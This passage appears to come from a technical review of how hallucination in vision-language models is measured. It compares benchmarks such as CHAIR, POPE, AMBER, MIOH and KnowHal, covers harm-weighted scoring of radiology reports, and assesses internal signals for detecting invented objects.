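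The table shows the results if every judge is right and the text is split into the 12 claims listed earlier. The POPE result also depends on the model's answers agreeing with its description and on the cat being one of the three absent objects in the questions. The VALOR-Eval result applies the rules for objects, attributes and relations to one description, although the benchmark uses separate images for each.

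| Protocol | What it counts | As written | Without the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, per mention | mentioned objects that are absent | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| POPE | right answers about objects | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Attribute check | false attributes of present objects | 5 of 7 (71.4%) | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |
| FaithScore | true claims of any kind | 5 of 12 (41.7%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
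| VALOR-Eval, objects | true objects | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| VALOR-Eval, attributes | true colours and counts | 1 of 3 (33.3%) | 1 of 3 (33.3%) |
| VALOR-Eval, relations | true positions | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| M-HalDetect, by sentence | sentences with an error | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| RLHF-V | corrections needed | 6, of which 1 is an object | 5, none of them an object |

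PROVE is not included here because it scores answers to specific questions. Its truthfulness score for the whole description would equal FaithScore's if all its matches were correct.

Removing the invented cat gives the description a perfect score on CHAIR and POPE, even though five errors remain. The attribute check gives the same result with or without the cat. FaithScore improves from 41.7% to 50%, but a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the model stopped inventing a cat or started describing the dog correctly. The sentence-level labels don't change, because the second sentence has other errors.

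FaithScore also counts the cat twice, once for the claim that it exists and once for the claim that it is in the corner, because it has no rule for skipping claims about absent objects. An annotator following Yu and colleagues' method could delete "and a cat in the corner" as a single correction. The description therefore has seven false claims under FaithScore and six errors under Yu and colleagues' method.

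## How a combined score misleads

FaithScore is a combined score, a single number computed from both object claims and attribute claims. Such a number makes it easy to rank models, but it can change for reasons unrelated to how often a model makes either error. The 2023 AMBER benchmark helps show how, because Wang and colleagues also published separate results for each type of question.

### How AMBER is scored

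AMBER has 1,004 images and labels for 337 kinds of object, compared with COCO's 80. Each model describes every image and then answers 14,216 yes/no questions.

| Type | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4,924 | 34.6% | Is there a cat in this image? |
| Attribute (state, number or action) | 7,628 | 53.7% | Is the umbrella open in this image? |
| Relation | 1,664 | 11.7% | Is there direct contact between the dog and the table in this image? |

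The final score averages the results of the two tasks:

$$\text{AMBER Score} = \frac{(1 - \text{CHAIR}) + \text{F1}}{2}$$

CHAIR is calculated from the descriptions and covers only objects, while F1 covers all the yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues depart from the usual F1 by treating "no" as the positive answer. Precision is therefore the share of a model's "no" answers that are right, and recall is the share of false claims that it rejects.

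Attributes count for less in the combined score than the number of attribute questions suggests. They don't affect the CHAIR half, and recall depends only on questions that contain a false claim. Every existence question contains one, because it asks about an absent object. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about half of the attribute questions and 41% of the relation questions contain a false claim. Existence questions therefore supply about 52% of the false claims, and attribute questions about 40%.

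Two open models from 2023, CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5, have almost the same AMBER Score:

| Measure | CogVLM | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions that are hallucinated (CHAIR) | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy on existence questions | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy on attribute questions | 66.8% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy on relation questions | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| F1 over all questions | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| AMBER Score | 83.4 | 83.5 |

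CogVLM invented fewer objects in both its descriptions and its answers, while LLaVA-1.5 was clearly better at judging attributes and relations. A reader who saw only the final scores would miss this difference and conclude that the two models were equally reliable.

### The mix of questions

AMBER's overall accuracy is close to the average of the three accuracies, weighted by the number of questions of each type. For LLaVA-1.5, the calculation is

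$$\frac{4924 \times 71.5 + 7628 \times 72.0 + 1664 \times 73.9}{14216} \approx 72.0$$

which is the overall accuracy that Wang and colleagues report. The same calculation comes within 0.6 points of the reported figure for each of the nine models they tested.

A different mix of questions could therefore change the ranking even if every model gave the same answers. Suppose a test has only existence and attribute questions, and a share *p* of them are about existence. CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5 would then have these accuracies:

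$$\text{CogVLM} = 73.3p + 66.8(1-p) \qquad \text{LLaVA-1.5} = 71.5p + 72.0(1-p)$$

CogVLM leads by 1.8 points on existence and trails by 5.2 on attributes, so it comes out ahead when

$$1.8p > 5.2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{5.2}{1.8 + 5.2} \approx 74\%$$

| Share of existence questions | CogVLM | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (AMBER's ratio without relations) | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
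| 80% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| 100% | 73.3% | 71.5% |

Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it needs only their published accuracies. In general, if one model leads by *a* points on existence and the other leads by *b* points on attributes, the first has the higher combined score when existence questions make up more than *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the total.

The mix of questions often doesn't affect which model scores higher, because a model that is better at both kinds will score higher with any mix. In 32 of the 36 pairs among the nine models, the same model had the higher accuracy on both existence and attributes. One of the other four pairs is GPT-4V and Qwen-VL, the two models with the highest AMBER Scores. GPT-4V led by 6.1 points on existence and Qwen-VL by 1.5 on attributes, so Qwen-VL would have scored higher overall if fewer than 20% of the questions had been about existence.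 A combined score is therefore fairly reliable for telling a good model from a bad one, but much less so for choosing between two good ones.

The attribute score is itself an average. CogVLM trailed LLaVA-1.5 by 10.8 points on number and 3.8 on state, but led by one point on action. If the test had treated number as a separate type, as some of the schemes described earlier do, the two models' attribute scores would have been much closer.

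### What a model can score without looking

The answer to every existence question in AMBER is "no", so a model that always said "yes" would score 0% on existence, and one that always said "no" would score 100%. Both would score about 50% on attributes, where half of the claims are true. A model's accuracy on the two types is therefore hard to compare unless its tendency to say "yes" or "no" is also known.

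The model that always says "no" would get an F1 of about 80% on AMBER's questions. About 66% of them contain a false claim, so its precision would be 66% and its recall 100%. That F1 is higher than those of six of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, including LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM. They also report accuracy over all questions so that a model can't look good by rejecting everything, but the AMBER Score uses F1. The CHAIR half of the score offers some protection, since a model can't do well on it by answering "no".

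The same imbalance makes existence F1 look better than attribute F1. When every right answer is "no", every "no" is right, so precision is 100% by construction. If *r* is the share of absent objects that a model rejects, then

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

which is higher than *r* unless *r* is 0 or 1. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 71.5% of absent objects and got an F1 of 83.3%. On attribute questions, a model can also lose precision by denying something true.

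GPT-4V rejected 89.6% of absent objects and 90.6% of false attributes, so it was about equally good at rejecting both kinds of false claim. Its F1 scores obscure this, because it looks clearly weaker on attributes (82.2%) than on existence (94.5%). The table compares it with four other models. The last column follows from the published accuracy and recall, given that half of the attribute claims are true.

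| Model | F1: existence | F1: attributes | Absent objects rejected | False attributes rejected | True attributes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 94.5% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 70% |
| Qwen-VL | 91.0% | 81.4% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 85% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.0% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 76% |
| CogVLM | 84.5% | 57.4% | 73.3% | 44.9% | 89% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% | 64.6% | 71.5% | 51.0% | 93% |

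GPT-4V had a lower F1 on attributes than on objects because it answered "no" to about 30% of the questions about true attributes, much as InstructBLIP did in H-POPE. CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5 had a lower F1 on attributes because they were worse at rejecting false attributes than absent objects. The F1 gap therefore reflects too many "no" answers from GPT-4V and too many "yes" answers from the other two models. AMBER has no questions about objects that are present, so its results can't show whether GPT-4V also answers "no" too often about those objects.

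Yan and colleagues negated AMBER's yes/no questions, as they did with POPE's. Qwen-VL-7B answered "yes" about a fifth of the time in both versions, so its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 44.0%. They also checked a sample of the original questions and found about 10% of them invalid, for example because the official answer was wrong.

Wang and colleagues concluded that models had little trouble with existence and more with attributes. Yan and colleagues found the opposite on their own benchmark, HQH, which uses open questions. For 28 of the 30 models and model versions they tested, the error rate was higher in the object category, which covers existence and count, than in the attribute category, which covers properties such as colour and action. GPT-4o's error rate was 30.9% for objects and 22.6% for attributes. Grouping count with existence doesn't explain this, because models did relatively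 well on count, whereas their average error rate on existence was 54%. A more likely reason is that an open question requires more than a "yes" or "no", though the two studies also used different images and models.

### What the name of a score covers

The name of a combined score can also mislead. Min and colleagues describe all four MIOH tasks as tests of object hallucination, and the overall score is the plain average of the four. The table lists this average with the task scores given earlier for the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

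| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 78.4% | 75.4% | +3.0 |
| Attributes | 57.8% | 57.9% | −0.1 |
| Position | 67.1% | 66.6% | +0.5 |
| Counting | 49.1% | 57.5% | −8.4 |
| Overall | 63.1% | 64.4% | −1.3 |

Someone who wanted the model that invents fewer objects might pick Gemini 2.5 Pro for its higher overall score, although GPT-5 did better on the existence task. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads overall because of counting, and without that task GPT-5 would lead by 67.8% to 66.6%. With the other three tasks weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead only if counting made up more than about 12% of the score. In MIOH, counting makes up 25%.

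The existence score also combines different skills. Some of its questions are about objects that would fit the scene but aren't there, such as a frying pan in a kitchen without one. These come closest to testing for object hallucination in the narrow sense, and GPT-5 got 88.6% of them right, compared with 81.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other questions are about objects that are small or partly hidden, and a model that misses one has omitted an object rather than hallucinated one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on those, with 80.7% compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.

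MIOH's questions also span several images, which makes them harder. GPT-5's accuracy on existence was 91.4% for the easy questions but 55.3% for a set that tests the effect of adding more images. Every model in the comparison did better when Min and colleagues asked about each image separately and combined the answers. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model keeps track of several images, so they aren't error rates for describing a single photograph.

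### The case for one number

There are still good reasons to want a single number. Someone choosing a model to caption photographs has to decide whether fewer invented objects make up for more wrong colours. A developer training a model to improve its score needs to know which trade-offs are worth making. If a benchmark reports only separate error rates, its users have to weigh them against each other themselves, and they may not say how they did it.

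This is a case for weighting errors by how much harm they do, which neither AMBER nor MIOH does. AMBER's overall accuracy counts accepting an absent object the same as accepting a false attribute, so the total weight of each type depends on how many questions the researchers wrote. MIOH gives each task a quarter of the score. Equal weights treat the errors as equally bad, though they may look neutral.

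Giving each type of error a fixed weight wouldn't solve the problem either. If a description of a street calls a red light green, that attribute error could get someone killed, while an invented bench across the road would probably do no harm. But an invented pedestrian crossing would be a dangerous object hallucination. A score meant to reflect harm has to weigh errors individually and account for how people will use the description.

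### Weighting errors by harm in radiology

Researchers have tried this with radiology reports, which models can now draft from X-rays and CT scans. A report is mostly a list of findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung). A finding that isn't in the image resembles an object hallucination, and a real finding reported with the wrong location or severity resembles an attribute error.

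*GREEN* (2024) uses a language model to sort errors into six categories. Its prompt, reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), lists false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, comparisons with an earlier scan that are absent from the reference report, and missing comparisons. *ReXErr* (2024) traces these categories to earlier research on model errors in radiology reports. *GREEN* counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, so an error's category doesn't determine how serious it is. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) adds a third level, "critical", for reports that contradict themselves.

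Attribute errors can be among the most dangerous. *ReEvalMed* (2025) notes that a wrong location may lead to a wrong diagnosis or an inappropriate procedure. According to *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side, including the removal of a patient's only working kidney.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) turns such judgments into explicit weights for chest X-ray reports. Each abnormal finding has a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it affects treatment but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it matters little and 0 if it is expected or harmless. The weight also depends on the patient. Calcium deposits in the aorta have a weight of 0 at age 75, but may have a weight of 0.5 at age 25.

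A finding that the draft describes correctly earns its full weight. Each significant attribute error, such as naming the wrong lung, adds 0.5 to a penalty *E*, which reduces the credit for that finding:

$$\text{credit} = w \times \frac{w}{w + E}$$

The score is the total credit minus the weights of all false findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. A further formula keeps negative scores above −1. Suppose the reference report contains only one abnormal finding, a tension pneumothorax, which is a life-threatening build-up of air around a lung. Different drafts would get these scores:

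| Draft report | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct finding | 1.00 |
| Correct finding, but in the wrong lung | 0.67 |
| Correct finding, plus a nodule that isn't there | 0.50 |
| Correct finding, plus an urgent finding that isn't there | 0.00 |
| Correct finding, plus a harmless finding that isn't there | 1.00 |
| No abnormal findings | 0.00 |

An attribute error therefore lowers the score more than some hallucinations do and less than others. Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit for a finding in the wrong lung because it still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem. That makes sense if, as they assume, a radiologist checks the draft against the image. If a doctor acted on the report without checking it, naming the wrong lung could be worse than missing the finding, and the weights would have to change.

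Weighting seems to bring automatic scores somewhat closer to radiologists' judgments. Baharoon and colleagues compared error counts with the number of significant errors that six radiologists found in four sets of 50 reports. The rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.74 for a plain count and 0.77 to 0.80 for a weighted one. This evidence is modest because the samples were small and the radiologists' count left out insignificant errors, which should favor a metric that gives those errors little or no weight.

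A bigger problem is that experts disagree about harm. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert errors that were meant to be clinically significant into rewritten CT reports. Two of four radiologists then read each of the 300 reports without knowing which errors were in it. Of the 1,582 errors they logged, 57% were hallucinations, meaning findings that the reference report didn't support. The radiologists judged 71% of these insignificant. The rank correlation between two radiologists' counts was 0.69 for all errors in a report but only 0.40 for significant ones. So a score weighted by harm depends partly on who sets the weights.

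Corbière and colleagues also provide some evidence in favour of a single number. Their system extracts and matches individual findings before it counts errors. When they instead asked the same language model how many significant errors a report contained, its answers agreed with the radiologists about as well as the system's counts did. The longer method has the advantage of showing which errors make up the total.

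A bad total score doesn't show whether a model missed too many findings or invented too many. Corbière and colleagues compared models that write CT reports with a fixed report that describes every scan as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the model's reports had a higher total of significant errors than the fixed report. Separate counts showed that the models recovered some real findings but added even more that the reference reports didn't support.

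### Pairing true and false questions

Another approach is to ask equal numbers of true and false questions about each type of claim and report the results for each type separately. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,800 images and eight questions about each. The questions cover four types of claim: the identity of the main thing in the picture (the "entity"), its attributes, its relations to other things, and background knowledge about it. For each type, one question is about something true and the other assumes something false. For example, a false entity question refers to a related thing that isn't in the picture, and a false attribute question misstates a property of the entity.

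The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the 14 models tested. To answer a false question correctly, the model has to reject the question's mistaken assumption.

| Model | Entity: true | Attribute: true | Entity: false | Attribute: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.6% | 84.8% | 40.1% | 57.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2 Mini | 93.0% | 91.8% | 27.1% | 49.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.6% | 84.0% | 31.8% | 52.8% |
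| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.9% | 88.9% | 52.9% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 79.4% | 22.3% | 35.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash did better on entities than on attributes when the question was about something true, and worse when the question assumed something false. Doubao Seed 2 Mini and Kimi K2.5 showed the same pattern. Averaging Gemini 3 Flash's results for true and false questions gives 66.4% for entities and 71.2% for attributes, which hides that it was better at identifying things than at describing them. Of the 14 models, 13 rejected false attributes more often than false entities, contrary to the impression from AMBER's F1 scores that attributes are harder.

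The comparison has limits. The entity questions require a model to identify a particular thing, so many of the mistakes may be misidentifications rather than inventions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to the false questions about entities and attributes. In a check of one model's answers, its grades matched people's on 92 out of 100 entity answers and 96 out of 100 attribute answers. Those error rates are too small to explain Gemini 3 Flash's 17.5-point gap, but they could matter for smaller gaps.

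KnowHal also has an overall score, which gives true and false questions equal weight. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first with 67.9%, ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B with 66.6%. Gemini 3 Flash leads by 9.7 points on true questions and Qwen3-VL-32B by 7.0 on false ones, so Qwen3-VL-32B would rank first if false questions made up more than about 58% of the score. Someone who mainly wants a model that resists misleading questions might reasonably prefer Qwen3-VL-32B.

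Li, Tan and colleagues also calculate a "Hallucination Proneness Score", for which lower is better:

$$\text{HPS} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on false questions}}{\text{accuracy on true questions}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A model can improve this score, where lower is better, by getting worse at the true questions. InternVL3.5-8B was right on 54.1% of the true questions and 33.3% of the false ones, for a score of 38.4%. Gemini 3 Flash was much better on both, with 86.6% and 49.3%, but its score was worse, at 43.0%. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore report the two accuracies alongside the ratio.

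## What object hallucinations show about a model

When a model reports a mouse next to a laptop and a keyboard and there is no mouse, it seems to have followed its expectations instead of the image. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The object is not in the image.
2. The scene or the preceding words make the object likely.
3. The model named the object because it was likely.
4. The model had enough information from the image to avoid the mistake.

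Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels suggest that most of the objects POPE lists as absent really are absent. The other claims are harder to establish. Counting the objects that models invent can show that they were likely, but only an experiment can show that their likelihood caused the mistake. If the image encoder lost the details of the desk, the model had little to rely on except which objects were likely.

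### Errors that match a language model's guesses

Rohrbach and colleagues compared the errors of captioning models with the guesses of two simpler predictors. One was an image classifier, which used the same visual features as the captioning models and gave each COCO category a probability of being in the picture. The other was a language model trained on COCO captions, which saw only the preceding words and ranked the possible next ones. An object word *w* then gets two scores:

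$$\text{image consistency} = P(w \mid \text{image}) \qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ among the language model's guesses}}$$

In one example, a model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The language model's top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, so "fork" has a language consistency of 1. The image classifier's top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

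Rohrbach and colleagues then removed parts of the TopDown model one at a time. The five resulting versions hallucinated objects in 10.8% to 25.7% of their captions. Versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions and further from the image classifier's.

This supports the view that expectation shapes the errors, but casts doubt on the claim that the models had enough information. The largest increase, from 14.2% to 25.7%, came when the researchers removed the features that record where things are in the picture. The models may have relied on the language prior because their visual information was poor.

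The two scores also overlap. The image classifier was also trained on COCO, so it may predict a fork because plates usually come with forks. An error that matches the classifier's prediction can therefore still come from learning which objects usually appear together.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that most hallucinated objects suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach. Dining tables were the most common hallucinated object for almost every model, often appearing after "sitting" or "top". In one case where the object didn't suit the scene, two models described cats "laying on top of a bed" in a bathroom. The words "laying on top of a" suggest a bed, even in a description of a bathroom.

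Li and colleagues looked at which objects four models from 2023 hallucinated. On average, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 object categories. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables. COCO is a reasonable guide to the object patterns these models learned, because most of their instruction data came from it.

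These figures count errors but don't give error rates. If a model mentions chairs ten times as often as kites and is wrong 5% of the time about each, it will invent ten times as many chairs as kites. POPE avoids this problem by asking about chosen objects, so its results are better evidence that models make more errors about likely objects. InstructBLIP's false-positive rate is much higher on the adversarial version of POPE than on the random one.

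### Why hallucinations come late

In the 2018 captions, which averaged nine words, hallucinated objects were the sixth word on average. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the earlier words may have triggered the hallucinations. But they give no average position for correct objects, and sentences such as "a cat sitting on a table" put most objects near the end anyway.

They also built a version of TopDown that could not name absent objects. After the original model hallucinated an object, the rest of its caption differed from the modified version's 47.3% of the time. In some captions, one hallucinated object led to another, such as a cat followed by a chair. But changing any word might have altered the rest of the sentence, so the percentage alone doesn't show that hallucinations affect later words more than other words do.

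Later studies, including AMBER, found that hallucinations also come late in longer descriptions. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reports the same for all the models it covers and describes two possible reasons. A model may infer new objects from those it has already mentioned, or it may describe large, obvious things before small ones, which are harder to recognise.

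To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the preceding words, the researchers asked models to start with the smallest and least obvious things in the picture. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the text, although the size of the effect varied between models. Difficulty therefore explains at least part of why hallucinations tend to appear late, and a late hallucination is weak evidence that the preceding words caused it.

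### Changing which objects appear together in training

If models invent objects because they have learned that certain objects appear together, breaking up those pairs in training should reduce these errors. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (*Let there be a clock on the beach*, 2022) tried this with two captioning models, UpDown and AoA. They gave the models a list of object labels as well as the usual visual features. They also swapped objects in some of the training captions and changed the labels to match, so "a person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog".

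They chose the replacement objects in three ways. The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With object labels | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With labels and random swaps | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| With labels and swaps that favour rare pairs | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| With labels and swaps that keep evening out the pairs | 5.9% | 6.2% |

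Most of the improvement came from the labels. For UpDown, the best kind of swap lowered the rate by only another half a point, and that gain disappeared when Biten and colleagues left adjectives in the captions. They suspect that the model learned new false associations from phrases such as "cute little broccoli".

Besides changing the pairs of objects, the swaps made the labels and captions conflict with the visual features, which stayed the same. For example, a model might be given the visual features of a person with a label for a fork and a caption about a fork. Such an example most easily teaches the model to rely on the labels. When Biten and colleagues removed the labels at test time, UpDown hallucinated in 9.2% of captions when trained without the swaps and 9.8% when trained with the best kind. When they removed the visual features instead, the swaps cut the rate from 35.8% to 20.2%.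 The swaps therefore made the model better at using labels but no better at using the picture alone.

Another of their results fits the expectation account better. The original UpDown hallucinated in 12.0% of captions for images with a pair of objects that rarely appear together, compared with 10.1% overall. AoA did so in 10.7%, compared with 9.1% overall. But unusual images may also be harder to recognise, so this evidence is correlational too.

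### Removing an object from the image

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, changed the images instead of the training. They edited 500 COCO photographs to produce 1,727 versions, each with every object of one kind erased. Software filled in the background, and annotators cleaned up shadows and other traces left behind, such as a cat's tail. The researchers then asked models the same yes/no questions about the original and edited images.

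If someone erases the only apple, the answer to "Is there an apple in this image?" should change from "yes" to "no". Each of the four possible pairs of answers has its own measure:

| Answer before | Answer after | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true understanding |
| yes | yes | positive stubbornness |
| no | no | negative stubbornness |
| no | yes | ignorance |

A fifth measure, indecision, is the rate at which the model's answer changed on questions about objects that the edit didn't affect.

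The results below are for 2023 models. The last column is the share of all absent objects that each model accepted, whether or not they had been in the original picture. It can be calculated from the precision and recall that Moon and colleagues report.

| Model | Yes, then no | Yes both times | No both times | No, then yes | Indecision | All absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
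| Shikra-7B | 52.7% | 31.2% | 15.7% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 12% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5% | 51.3% | 14.6% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 25% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6% | 72.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3% | 72.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 34% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 39% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.9% of all individual questions correctly, but it got both answers in the pair right for only 24.3% of the erased objects. Moon and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that ordinary accuracy includes lucky guesses. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a correct pair requires two right answers. The correct answer to about 68% of all questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get about 68% accuracy and no correct pairs.

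A general yes-bias could also produce many of the pairs of "yes" answers, but not all of them. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" for about 34% of all absent objects and 72% of the erased ones. Across the six models, the rate for erased objects was 1.7 to 3 times the overall rate. This difference is consistent with context making a model more likely to answer "yes", since an erased object still suits the scene it came from.

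We would also expect this result if the models couldn't detect the edit clearly. Moon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text and supplies the image encoder for many vision-language models. They compared the relevant part of each picture with the object's name. The average score fell only from 53.7 to 47.9 when the object was removed, and they suggest that the encoder may cause some of the hallucinations. BEAF therefore shows that these models often answered "yes" when the object was absent, but not whether the encoder or the language model was responsible.

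### Confusion among several objects

In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced ROPE, a test in which a model names five objects marked with red boxes, choosing each name from a list of 50. The table gives the share of correct names on images from outside the datasets' training sets, both when the model names all five objects together and when it gets a separate question about each.

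| Model | Same kind: together | Same kind: separately | Different kinds: together | Different kinds: separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 63.1% | 71.9% | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 79.4% | 77.9% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4V | 63.1% | 64.9% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 79.8% | 54.5% | 53.7% |

All four models did much worse when the five objects were of different kinds, even when asked about each object in a standalone question, so their earlier answers can't explain the difference. Naming the objects together made the two LLaVA models do worse but hardly affected GPT-4V or GPT-4o.

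Text does matter in some of these errors. The researchers tested LLaVA models on images where the first four marked objects were the same and the fifth was different, and supplied the correct names for the first four. The models then misnamed the fifth object in almost every case, usually by repeating the earlier name. When asked about the same objects separately, they named them correctly 23.4% of the time. This is a kind of language prior, but it comes from repetition, not from which objects usually appear together.

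ROPE's errors are misidentifications, since every box contains an object. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a whisk next to a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but called it a fork when it had to name several objects. Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest that the model associates knives with forks, but a whisk also looks somewhat like a fork, which could explain the error too. If the picture had no fork, CHAIR would count the error as a hallucination in either case.

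They also checked whether one LLaVA model made more errors on small objects. The size of the individual object made no clear difference, but errors were more common when all the objects of that kind together took up little of the picture. This doesn't establish how much size matters in ordinary descriptions, because the red boxes marked where the model should look.

### Weak encoders and ignored evidence

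*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) tests the role of the image encoder more directly by replacing the one in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's average accuracy on POPE was 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. Missing an object that is present also lowers accuracy, so some of the gain may come from fewer omissions.

By contrast, *NoLan* (2026) reports that when the full LLaVA-1.5 model hallucinated an object, its encoder, used without the language model, usually identified correctly whether the object was present. Where the encoder was right, the information was available but the full model failed to use it. However, the test used POPE's random version, where the absent objects are often unrelated to the scene and so easier to rule out.

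Both results can be true, because different hallucinations can have different causes. *DO-Bench* (2026) is designed to separate them. One part keeps the image the same and adds text that makes an object seem increasingly likely. The other makes the visual evidence clearer, moving from the full scene to a close-up. A model that fails mainly in the first part relies on expectation over the image, while one that improves with the close-up had trouble perceiving the object. The models differed in how sensitive they were to the added text and the clearer view. The balance may also differ by type of error. For attributes, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's response to the image explains false "yes" answers better than its language prior does.

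*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) intervenes inside models using activation patching, which replaces some of the values a model computes with values from another run to see whether the output changes. In five models, it found a pathway linked to hallucination on the adversarial version of POPE. Suppressing that pathway reduced object hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. This is causal evidence about where an error arises in the model, but the pathway could carry either an expectation or a poor reading of the image.

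### Signals inside the model

If a model hallucinates objects because it ignores the image, it might be possible to detect them from its internal workings as it writes. *Robustness of Internal Signals* compares seven ways of detecting hallucinated objects in captions, using AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucinated object a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%.

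The researchers added a method that uses only the word's position in the caption, without the image or the model.

| Signal | Average of six models | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 81.3% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| Attention to earlier words in the caption (PAS) | 81.2% | 83.4% | 77.1% |
| **Position in the caption** | 80.5% | 84.6% | 74.2% |
| Similarity to the image and the prompt (GLSim) | 79.5% | 82.8% | 64.7% |
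| How strongly the image alone predicts the word (IC) | 76.2% | 74.8% | 69.1% |
| Similarity to the image (CL) | 73.2% | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| Uncertainty over the next token (entropy) | 71.9% | 73.6% | 68.5% |
| Low probability of the chosen token (NLL) | 70.3% | 72.2% | 66.5% |

Position did almost as well as the best signals on average and beat all of them on LLaVA-1.5-13B. It was less useful for Qwen3-VL-8B, so attention may add more information in some newer models.

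The two attention signals depend heavily on an object's position in the caption. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, the object scored as less likely to be hallucinated on both signals. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the object late in the caption. By comparing the two changes in LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed 93% of the drop in SVAR and 98% of the drop in PAS to position. Both signals also worked nearly as well when the model received a blank grey picture with the original caption, whereas token probability and entropy became useless.

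This shortcut fails when the order of description changes. When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to describe the smallest things first, SVAR and PAS performed close to chance. Under the usual request, combining all the signals with position raised AUROC from about 83% for position alone to 89%, so some of the signals contain information that position does not.

The researchers also use the blank picture to sort hallucinations by cause. If the model still predicts the invented object without the image, they classify the hallucination as language-based. The signals from inside the model detect these hallucinations better than token probability and entropy do, but not those that changed with the image. A detector with a good overall score may therefore miss many errors that begin with poor vision.

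Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, found that the ranking of signals also changes between captions and yes/no questions. Their detector, CADMP, measures how attention to the image shifts from one layer to the next. It also hides the part of the image that received the most attention and measures how much the probability of the word being checked falls.

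| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B: captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B: POPE | InternVL2.5-4B: captions | InternVL2.5-4B: POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 80.9% | 70.2% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Entropy | 72.6% | 81.1% | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| CADMP | 87.4% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 81.1% |

SVAR was much better than entropy on captions but much worse on POPE. CADMP was the best on captions for all three models Wen and colleagues tested, but about as good as entropy on POPE. POPE's yes/no answers come at the start of the response, so position can't help there. Part of CADMP's advantage on captions could therefore come from position, which Wen and colleagues don't include in their comparison.

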